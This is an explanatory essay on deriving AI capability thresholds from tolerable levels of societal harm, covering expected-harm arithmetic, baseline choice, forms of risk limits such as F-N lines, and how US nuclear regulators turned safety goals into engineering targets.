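# Deriving AI capability thresholds from acceptable levels of societal risk

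## Working back from tolerable harm to a capability limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards, restrict access to the model or halt work on it. Companies that build the most advanced models rely on these thresholds to manage risks such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. They have mostly picked the levels by judgment. A more principled method, at least on paper, is to decide first how much harm a society will tolerate, then work back to the level of ability at which a model would cause more than that. This requires estimates of how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, how much a model helps them and how much damage follows.

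The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. Examples include the Claude, Gemini and GPT series. Developers cannot easily separate these models' useful skills from the dangerous ones, since a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist design a toxin. They therefore test for dangerous capabilities before release. Some tests are exams in subjects such as virology. In others, the model attacks a simulated company network, or specialists try to get harmful advice out of it. An uplift study compares a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that uses other tools. All these tests measure ability under test conditions, but not how many people would misuse the model or how many would die if one of them succeeded.

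A safety framework is a company's public plan for acting on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong, and more than a dozen firms have followed. The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. For instance, if a model can guide a beginner through making a known chemical weapon, then the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must still judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and that judgment is mostly qualitative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, but they differ in how they define thresholds and how often they require tests.

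Many of these documents followed a promise that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company is to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It must not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring below those thresholds. A footnote lets companies define thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reproduces the text with comments, counted only three signatories that already had thresholds (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and all three had based them on capability. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's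 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the best way to model these risks.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits for decades. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that capability thresholds have so far served as a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for combining the two, and later work builds on that argument. A risk threshold limits harm directly, but nobody can reliably check whether a model has crossed it. A company can check a capability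 threshold far more easily, but without a risk estimate, nobody knows how much harm to expect from a model that stays below it.

### The equation and its inversion

Joining them takes a risk model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as two jobs done together: mapping the causal path from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. For deliberate misuse the arithmetic at the end is short. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three quantities for each kind of attack: the number of attempts a year (N), the probability that one attempt succeeds (p) and the average harm per success (h). The product is the expected harm per year. They then subtract the same product for a world without the model:

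added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with the AI model and 0 marks values without it. If several kinds of attack matter, the total is the sum of their differences. A model could raise any of the three factors by leading people to attempt attacks they would otherwise never have started, correcting the mistakes that make attempts fail, or suggesting a worse weapon.

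The equation calculates the added harm, in deaths or dollars, from six estimates. To work backwards, an analyst sets the added harm to a limit L and solves for the success probability p₁, the unknown that a model's ability most directly affects.

Besides a number, L needs a period, a territory and a list of the attacks it covers. A limit that covers fewer attacks should be stricter. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the same total. For AI, they suggest that a twelve-month period would suit the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside it.

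Next comes the risk model, with its estimates of N, p and h in both worlds. Ideally it would contain every path from the model to harm. Koessler and colleagues think this out of reach for a general-purpose technology and would start with a few key scenarios. The total then leaves out whatever harm the missing scenarios would cause, which is a reason to set L lower than the harm a society would really accept. With the estimates in hand, the tolerable success probability follows by rearranging the equation:

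p₁ ≤ (L + N₀ × p₀ × h₀) ÷ (N₁ × h₁)

The last step is to find the test score that corresponds to p₁. Anterola and colleagues call a test suitable for this purpose a key risk indicator. It must leave room above current scores, other groups must have replicated it, and it must be relevant to the attack in question. For cyberattacks, they chose a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and with so few runs the true rate could lie anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Success also kept rising as models were given more computation per run, so a threshold is meaningful only if it specifies that amount. Real companies also have defences that a test network may lack. This step from test score to real-world success looks like the weakest, because the others can at least draw on incident records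 or expert estimates.

### A toy case

Suppose a government will tolerate 100 added deaths a year from one kind of biological attack. Without AI, there are 20 serious attempts a year, and a successful attack kills 50,000 people. (These figures are invented.) If an AI model changes only the probability that an attempt succeeds, the added deaths per year equal 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 times the rise in that probability. The largest tolerable rise is 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

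That amounts to only 0.002 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years, so incident records could not show in time whether a model had stayed within the limit. A direct experiment would also be impractical. If attackers succeed 0.10% of the time without the model, distinguishing that rate from 0.11% by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) would take about 1.6 million attempts with the model and as many without.

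Risk modellers avoid this problem by splitting an attack into stages. Anterola and colleagues multiply the stages' success probabilities, each conditional on success in the earlier stages. Raising the overall chance of success from 0.10% to 0.11% is an increase of one tenth, which a model could produce by raising the success rate of a single stage from 50% to 55% and leaving the others unchanged. A large but conceivable experiment, with some 1,600 participants in each group, could detect that change in the single stage. However, a group skilled enough to get through the first stage is more likely than average to get through the second, so modellers cannot simply multiply success rates measured in separate samples of people.

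The tenth in that example depends on the assumed baseline of 0.1%. If attempts stay at 20, the tolerable rise in percentage points is the same for any baseline, but the tolerable rise as a proportion of the baseline changes. This matters because people who judge how much a model helps tend to think in proportions, such as "twice as likely to succeed".

| Success probability without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | Tolerable probability with AI, 20 attempts | Tolerable probability with AI, 30 attempts |
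|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.02% (double the baseline) | 0.013% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.11% (a tenth higher) | 0.073% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.01% (a hundredth higher) | 0.67% |

The last column shows what happens if the model also draws in new attackers, so that attempts rise from 20 to 30. The newcomers succeed at the old rate even if the model teaches them nothing. At a baseline of 0.1%, ten more attempts a year bring 10 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 500 added deaths, five times the limit, even without uplift. To stay within 100, the success probability would have to fall below what it was without AI, which no limit on a model's ability can achieve. The developer would have to keep would-be attackers away from the model, or the government would have to accept a higher limit. Only the top row, where attackers almost never succeed, still leaves room for uplift, a third as much as with 20 attempts.

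So the same limit of 100 deaths can permit a model that doubles an attacker's chances of success, or forbid one that does not improve them at all. The result depends on the baseline probability of success and how the number of attempts changes in response to the model, which dangerous-capability tests do not measure.

### The choice of baseline

Subtracting the harm "without the model" requires deciding what the world without it contains. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, provided the increase is given in absolute numbers, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines: human performance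 without AI, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

In the toy case, the choice of baseline determines whether a new model complies. Suppose a rival has already released a model that raised the success probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, with attempts steady at 20. That model adds 1,000 deaths a year. A second model of equal ability is ten times over the limit if the baseline predates AI. If the baseline includes the rival's model, the second model adds nothing, and a slightly more capable one could raise the probability to 0.21% and still comply. Ten such steps, each within the limit, would add another 1,000 deaths a year. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn of this pattern, in which every model looks safe by itself while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable.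 The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that comparing new models only with older AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

There is a serious argument for the moving baseline. If dangerous help is already freely available, withholding one more model saves few lives, and the Forum notes that a baseline fixed in 2023 could handicap careful developers while careless ones go ahead. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that companies can act on it safely. A company can rarely verify how capable a competitor's model is or how good its safeguards are, and some harms grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

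The fixed baseline seems right for a limit meant to express how much harm a society will tolerate, because the public bears the combined harm from all companies. The equation does not, however, determine how to divide 100 deaths a year among several developers.

### Why the result should inform the threshold and not determine it

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two uses of a risk threshold. In direct use, a company estimates the risk of a particular model before training or releasing it, and adds safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way. In indirect use, or backward derivation, the company uses the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds in advance, then tests its models against those. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they consult their safety goals before imposing new requirements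 on power plants.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, to set capability thresholds, and possibly also directly, in case the capability thresholds are set wrongly or go out of date. They criticise existing practice partly because companies had asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but seldom how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found much the same gap two years later.

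They give several reasons for setting a risk limit. A limit covers harm to outsiders, which a company might otherwise neglect. Stating it in a common unit such as expected deaths lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they concede that risk estimates would do this even without a limit. A limit also obliges the company to act on its estimates, while leaving it free to find cheaper or better safeguards than a regulator would have prescribed. Their most interesting argument is that the limit should be set before the model is finished, because afterward the company has every incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. They admit that the company would then have an incentive to underestimate the risk instead. The toy case shows how easily this could happen, since whoever chooses the baseline success probability nearly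 determines the result.

The main objection they raise to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the inputs. A second objection is that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has countless consequences that its maker cannot foresee and should not have to answer for. They would therefore restrict the limit to certain harms, especially large ones from single events for which no other company in the chain could answer. They also suggest making low estimates harder to engineer by having regulators check the figures, or by having separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack without seeing the total. Using separate assessors would help against a biased assessor, but less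 against a biased choice of stages. The last objection is that it is morally difficult to say how much a life is worth or how cautious to be when so little is certain. They answer that companies already settle these questions implicitly each time they release a model.

They conclude that, until the estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform where a capability threshold is set but not determine it. In practice, companies would consider the calculation alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of defence. A company might estimate that a capability threshold allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability brings large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. If the risk threshold were used directly, a breach might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further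 tests, without forbidding release. This is sensible given how fragile the estimates are, but it also gives companies back some of the discretion that the limit was meant to remove, since they will have reason to distrust nearly every estimate for some time.

Anterola and colleagues, who did the full calculation for cyberattacks, take the same view of their own results. They set their lowest threshold at the point where a model first completes the whole simulated attack, and they say this threshold would still hold if their figures for expected damage changed.

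Experts, on average, only mildly support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, collected in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Support for the idea averaged 0.54. Respondents from private companies were neutral at −0.08, and everyone else averaged 0.70. Respondents averaged exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. They agreed much more strongly (1.23) that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes such thresholds hard to set and check. The exact averages deserve little weight, because Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal and the sample leaned on a network of policy experts around the OECD. The gap between company staff and the rest is harder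 to dismiss, because company staff would have to apply the thresholds.

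## Capping expected deaths or capping the chance of a catastrophe

A limit of 100 added deaths a year, as in the toy case, caps an average. It treats an activity that kills 100 people every year the same as one that kills nobody for a thousand years and then 100,000 people in a day. Many regulators consider the second activity worse and write limits that penalise it.

### Four forms of limit

The simplest form caps expected deaths. An analyst lists the possible death tolls in a year (n₁, n₂ and so on), multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results:

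p₁ × n₁ + p₂ × n₂ + … ≤ L

An exceedance limit caps the yearly chance of an event that kills at least some chosen number of people, n*:

P(deaths ≥ n*) ≤ q

This ignores every event smaller than n*, and also how far above n* a disaster goes.

An F-N line sets such a cap for every size at once. F(n) is the average number of events a year that kill at least n people. Engineers plot it against n on logarithmic axes, and the whole curve must stay on or below a straight line:

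F(n) ≤ C ÷ nᵃ for every n

C sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. With a slope of −1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and with a slope of −2, a hundred times as rare.

The fourth form caps the average death toll in the worst years. Banks apply it to financial losses under the name "expected shortfall". If q is the share of years that count as the worst (1%, say), the limit is:

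(sum of pᵢ × nᵢ over the worst years) ÷ q ≤ M

A 10% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 100 million deaths both average 100 deaths a year, so a cap on expected deaths doesn't distinguish between them, while a cap on the chance of a catastrophe can.

| Measure | 10% chance of 1,000 deaths | One-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 100 |
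| Chance of 1,000 deaths or more | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of 1 million deaths or more | 0 | 1 in a million |
| F-N line of slope −1 through the first danger | On the line | On the line |
| F-N line of slope −2 through the first danger | On the line | 100,000 times over |
| Average deaths in the worst 10% of years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 1,000 | 10,000 |

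The line of slope −1 through the first danger, F = 100 ÷ n, also passes through the second, which is 100 million deaths once in a million years. The line of slope −2 through the first danger, F = 100,000 ÷ n², allows 100 million deaths only once in 100 billion years. An exceedance limit can rank the two dangers in either order, depending on n*.

The form of the limit affects the capability threshold. In the toy case, where each successful attack killed 50,000 people, a cap of 100 expected deaths allowed 0.002 extra successes a year, while the line of slope −2 allows 0.00004. For the same model and attackers, the tolerable rise in an attacker's chance of success is therefore fifty times smaller under the line.

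### Whether a large disaster should count for more than its deaths

People react more strongly to one crash that kills ten than to ten crashes that kill one each, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by engineers at Sandia National Laboratories. The survey calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and anything steeper risk averse, though it also reports that the International Maritime Organization recommends −1 as an expression of risk aversion. Norway's rule for ammunition stores instead accounts for this aversion by multiplying expected deaths by a factor that depends on the size of the accident, then capping the result (*Acceptable risk from ammunition storage*, 2026).

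Aversion to catastrophes has better justifications than public feeling. A disaster that killed 100 million people would also wreck hospitals, supply chains and governments, causing further deaths that the analyst may not have counted. Another reason is that estimates are least reliable for the rarest events. Koessler and colleagues favour a safety margin that widens as the harm becomes more severe and less reversible.

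A further reason is that a line of slope −1 can allow many more expected deaths than the cap of 100 a year it appears to match. Suppose attacks of every size from 1,000 to 100 million deaths happen exactly as often as the line allows. Expected deaths then come to about 1,250 a year, because each tenfold range of sizes adds about 230 to the original 100. On the line of slope −2, the total stays below 200, however large the biggest attack. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, gives a smaller example in which two systems both just meet the same line, yet one has 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other.

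But steep slopes have strange implications. Høj shows that a slope of −2 means valuing each death in proportion to the number of people killed in the same accident. If a death in an accident that kills one person counts for 7 million Swiss francs, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts for 7 billion. The extra weight on the larger accident is nearly 7 trillion francs. With a slope of −3 it is 7,000 trillion, though the whole world's yearly income is below 100 trillion.

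The two dangers in the table show the problem more clearly. A slope of −2 implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths is as bad as 10,000 attacks a year that kill 1,000 people each. A government that applied those weights would accept 10 million deaths every year to remove a danger that averages 100 deaths a year, which hardly anyone would agree to.

Høj would instead estimate the indirect consequences of a large disaster and count them explicitly. For example, if the collapse of health care would double the deaths from a pandemic, the analyst can double the harm per successful attack. This approach seems better because readers can use evidence to challenge that correction, which they can't do with an extra weight of 100,000 implied by the slope of a line.

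### The charge that F-N lines are inconsistent

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) objected to F-N lines of any slope. Whether an activity passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line, so the test leaves out the rest of the curve, however much or little harm it represents.

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious fault. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates it with two systems, such as chemical plants. One has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years, and the other has one that kills 100 every century. Each exactly meets the limit F = 1 ÷ n. If a regulator judges them together and doubles the allowance to 2 ÷ n, the pair should exactly meet its limit too. But accidents that kill 10 or more happen 0.11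 times a year across the pair, against an allowance of 0.2, so the pair uses only 55% of its limit. The owner could therefore add risk, even though neither plant has become safer. By the same arithmetic, both plants could exceed their own limits by half and still pass if judged together.

This does not happen with expected deaths. Each plant averages one death a year, so the pair averages two, which equals the doubled allowance. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising the average harm from accidents, or "expected disutility". Their measure of harm could still give extra weight to large accidents, so the argument counts against lines but not against aversion to such accidents.

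A regulator could avoid the inconsistency by drawing a single line for the total risk, but only if it never divided that total. The Federal Railroad Administration survey recommends a similar approach for trains, adding up the risk over the whole route, because a limit per kilometre would let a longer route carry more risk. A regulator of AI would have to divide the total at some point, among companies or between biological attacks and cyberattacks, and the inconsistency would return.

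Many regulators draw two lines, an upper one above which risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it is negligible. Between them, the operator must show that reducing the risk further would cost too much for what it would achieve. An inconsistency matters less when officials still look at the whole case. The best argument for lines, though, is that calculating average harm requires estimating the chance of the very largest disasters, and those estimates are the least reliable.

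### When the average depends on events nobody has seen

If a danger has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 million people, its average of 100 deaths a year comes entirely from that single outcome. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, but a thousand years of records would almost certainly still contain no deaths.

The same trouble arises whenever harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that frequency falls so slowly with size that a few giant events can account for much of the total. Terrorist attacks and epidemics have this pattern. Suppose there is a 10% yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that frequency falls steadily with size up to a maximum of 100 million deaths. If attacks ten times as deadly are 16 times as rare, expected deaths are about 550 a year. If they are 10 times as rare, the figure is 1,250, and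 if they are only 6 times as rare, it is about 5,450. The chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is the same in all three cases. Without the maximum, the average would be infinite in the last two. An average calculated from past events also tends to jump each time an event breaks the record for size.

A limit on the average of the worst years is no more stable, because that average depends almost entirely on the tail. The probability of exceeding 1,000 deaths stays at 10% in all three cases, which makes it much easier to estimate, but only because it ignores whether the attack kills 1,000 people or 100 million. Setting separate limits on the probability of exceeding, say, 1,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths would fix most of this problem, but would introduce some of the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander described.

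The average number of deaths remains finite even if extinction is among the outcomes, because an event cannot kill more than the world's population of about 8 billion. A cap of 100 expected deaths a year would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 80 million. The line of slope −2 from the earlier example would allow about 1 in 640 trillion, which no evidence could confirm.

Deaths may also be the wrong measure of harm, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If those lives count even a little, the harm could be many times 8 billion deaths, and a cap on expected harm would push the tolerable probability of extinction toward zero. Leaving them out makes extinction only slightly worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the moral judgments that make it hard to choose an acceptable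 level of risk.

Averaging is harder to defend when the risk is extinction. A society that suffers many separate accidents over the decades will experience something close to the average, but after extinction there are no later years to balance the loss. This favours a separate, very low limit on the chance of extinction, alongside a cap on expected deaths from everything else. Some regulators have tried to forbid the worst outcomes altogether. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, Belgium and Hong Kong rule out industrial accidents that kill more than 1,000 people, but nobody can prove that the frequency of such accidents is exactly zero.

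### Where the number comes from

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to choose an acceptable level of risk: looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

British regulators have looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Such comparisons depend a lot on whether people chose the risk. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded in 1969 that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times higher when they are voluntary. The fact that many people drive is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the risk of a pandemic started by a stranger with a chatbot's help. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts that Starr also thought acceptance of a risk cannot be separated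 from how people perceive it.

Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from one another. Koessler and colleagues found that many cap individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person, at one in a million. That limit works badly for a technology that could affect everyone, since one in a million for each of 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths a year.

There is far less agreement about large accidents. Citing the railway survey, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The first figure is for the transport of dangerous goods in Britain and the second is for industrial sites and road tunnels in Switzerland. The British formula in the survey actually gives 1 in 10 million, which would make the spread 10,000-fold instead of 100,000-fold. The upper lines, above which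 risk is unacceptable, do differ by a factor of 100,000:

| Upper limit in the Federal Railroad Administration survey | Formula | Yearly limit at 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 0.1 ÷ n | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 0.001 ÷ n | 1 in a million |
| Belgium, industrial sites | 0.01 ÷ n² | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | 0.001 ÷ n² | 1 in a billion |
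| Switzerland, industrial sites and road tunnels | 0.001 ÷ n² | 1 in a billion |

Part of this disagreement comes from the units. The Swiss limit applies to one site or 100 metres of tunnel, while the British one covers all the dangerous goods that pass a community. The limits also have different slopes, so the gap between them widens as the number of deaths rises. They differ by a factor of 1,000 at 10 deaths, and would differ by a factor of 10 billion at 100 million deaths, which is far beyond anything either was meant for. When an industrial limit is applied to engineered pandemics, the result therefore depends mostly on its slope.

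If two risk limits differ by some factor, the capability thresholds derived from them differ by the same factor. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year at an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Under the loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues report, a model could raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 1 in 20 million, and under the strictest, by up to 1 in 2 trillion.

Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits, and shipping is the main exception. The Federal Railroad Administration survey rejects this method for trains carrying gas, partly because it requires a price on human life. It recommends the figures from an existing standard for gas plants, which lay in the middle of the range. Koessler and colleagues think AI may still need a full cost-benefit analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*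 describes a Dutch approach that combines the methods. It limits individual risk for the sake of fairness, limits societal risk to prevent large accidents, and separately weighs the costs of safety against its benefits.

### The forms that AI proposals use

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They set no limit on harm for AI that automates AI research, because it does not lead to one particular kind of damage. Instead, they look for a model that breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress.

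*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually stating risk limits as probability multiplied by severity. For now, it would accept a yearly probability for a described scenario, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is an exceedance limit with a vague n*, since "damage" could mean an hour without power in one town or a national blackout lasting weeks.

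Koessler and colleagues do not specify which form a limit should take. One of their examples caps the rise in the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage, which is an exceedance limit on marginal risk. They also observe that regulators more often set limits for several death tolls than a single limit on expected deaths.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses an F-N line in arguing that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable, but gives no figures for the line's height or slope. Yao reasons that the potential damage grows without bound as AI becomes more capable, so the tolerable probability of catastrophe must fall to zero. If damage is measured in deaths, however, it cannot exceed the size of the population, so the tolerable probability stays above zero at any slope.

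Official and company documents are even vaguer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present". The advice doesn't include a probability or death toll. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which resembles a limit on expected harm but has no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company 4% on setting a risk tolerance and recommends that it state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

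## How nuclear and aviation regulators turn risk goals into engineering targets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both put a number on tolerable harm and worked back from it to limits that engineers can check, which most AI companies avoid doing. These limits are surrogate targets, meaning measurable limits that stand in for a broader risk goal. For example, engineers can't measure how many people a reactor will kill over its lifetime, but they can estimate how often its pumps and valves will fail. Both agencies' calculations are short and depend on a few bold assumptions.

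### From a neighbour's risk to a limit on meltdowns

Under the Safety Goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The commission attached two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the commission thought 0.1% was low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry. It did not claim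 that a plant above 0.1% would be dangerous.

Checking a plant against these objectives directly requires a full probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate how often each would happen. They then work out whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would kill. An example in the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) starts with 13 types of initial fault, such as a loss of outside power, and branches into 1,536 chains of events.

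The later steps are the slowest and least certain, so NRC staff usually stop earlier and check how often two events are expected to happen. Core damage should happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once per 100,000 reactor-years.

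An appendix to the 2007 study connects these limits to the goals. Other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for early deaths is 5 in 10 million. A neighbour's risk is the frequency of each possible release times the chance that it kills that neighbour, summed over all releases. NRC staff replaced this sum with a single worst case from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, in which the containment opens wide before anyone has evacuated. Such a release would kill a given person within a mile with a probability of about 3%. At the limit of one release in 100,000 years, the risk is therefore:

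0.00001 × 0.03 = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million a year

The calculation for cancer has the same form, with the added assumption that containment fails every time the core is damaged.

| | Early death, within 1 mile | Fatal cancer, within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Goal (0.1% of that risk) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Surrogate target per reactor-year | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 |
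| Chance that the worst accident kills a given neighbour | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reverses this calculation, dividing each goal by the chance of death from the accident. This gives limits of 1.67 in 100,000 for large early releases and 5 in 10,000 for core damage, which the NRC rounded down to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The rounding alone makes the core-damage limit five times stricter than the cancer goal requires.

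The core-damage limit long predates the calculation that appears to derive it. The expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal in 1980. An industry group proposed the same figure in 1981, reasoning that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island in 1979 should happen no more than once in several decades across the country. The commission included the figure in its 1983 draft, dropped it from the final goals and brought it back in 1990 as a useful benchmark. The 2007 appendix therefore confirmed that an existing figure was strict enough. The limit on large early releases is closer to a true derivation, because NRC staff proposed it in 1997 after using existing risk studies to estimate what frequency would satisfy the early-death goal.

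In 1986 the commission also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". Its staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any they could find would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals it was meant to serve, and the commission let them stop looking.

### The gap between surrogate and goal

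The worst-case assumption matters more than the rounding. White notes that the release behind the 3% figure accounts for only 8% of Surry's estimated early-death risk, and the accident behind the 0.4% figure accounts for less than 0.2% of its cancer risk. White's listed contributions to early-death risk add up to about 1.6 in 100 million a year, about one-thirtieth of the goal. These figures all come from one plant, and another plant's data would give different limits.

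Newer models of severe accidents widen the gap. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, cites a 1.5 in a million chance of early death for the most serious release at one plant, while the older calculation used 3%. With the newer figure, a plant that just met the limit on large early releases would be over 20,000 times safer than the goal requires, compared with less than twice as safe in the 2007 calculation. The result changed because analysts revised their estimates of how quickly a release develops and whether people would have time to leave, not because reactors had become that much safer.

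The NRC's goals are fractions of other risks, so taken literally, they change whenever those risks do. White reports that accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses. That increase would let reactors expose their neighbours to a third more risk. Cancer deaths fell from 2 to 1.4 per 1,000 between 1999 and 2022, which would tighten the other goal by 30%. The NRC has avoided both changes by keeping its old figures.

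Like other limits on individual risk, the goals work better for a hazard at a fixed site than for one that reaches everyone. Applied to all 340 million Americans, the early-death goal would allow about 170 deaths a year, not far from the 100 in the toy case.

Finally, the goals count only deaths. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident killed few people, if any, but the accident forced more than 100,000 to leave their homes. NRC staff had considered a goal for land contamination in 2000 and decided that the tools for predicting it were too weak. After Fukushima, the commission chose only to update its guidance on costs. The strict limit on core damage unintentionally fills some of this gap, because a plant that rarely damages its core will also rarely contaminate the land around it. A surrogate target that is stricter than the goal requires can protect against harms the goal leaves out,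 so relaxing it to the level calculated from the goal could remove that protection.

### What the goals oblige a plant to do

The goals are not legally binding on plants. The commission published them in 1983 for a two-year trial, during which its staff could not use them in licensing. In its final statement of 1986, the commission said that plants meeting the goals still had to obey the regulations. In 1990 it added that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, even though the plants it had sampled did better than the goals.

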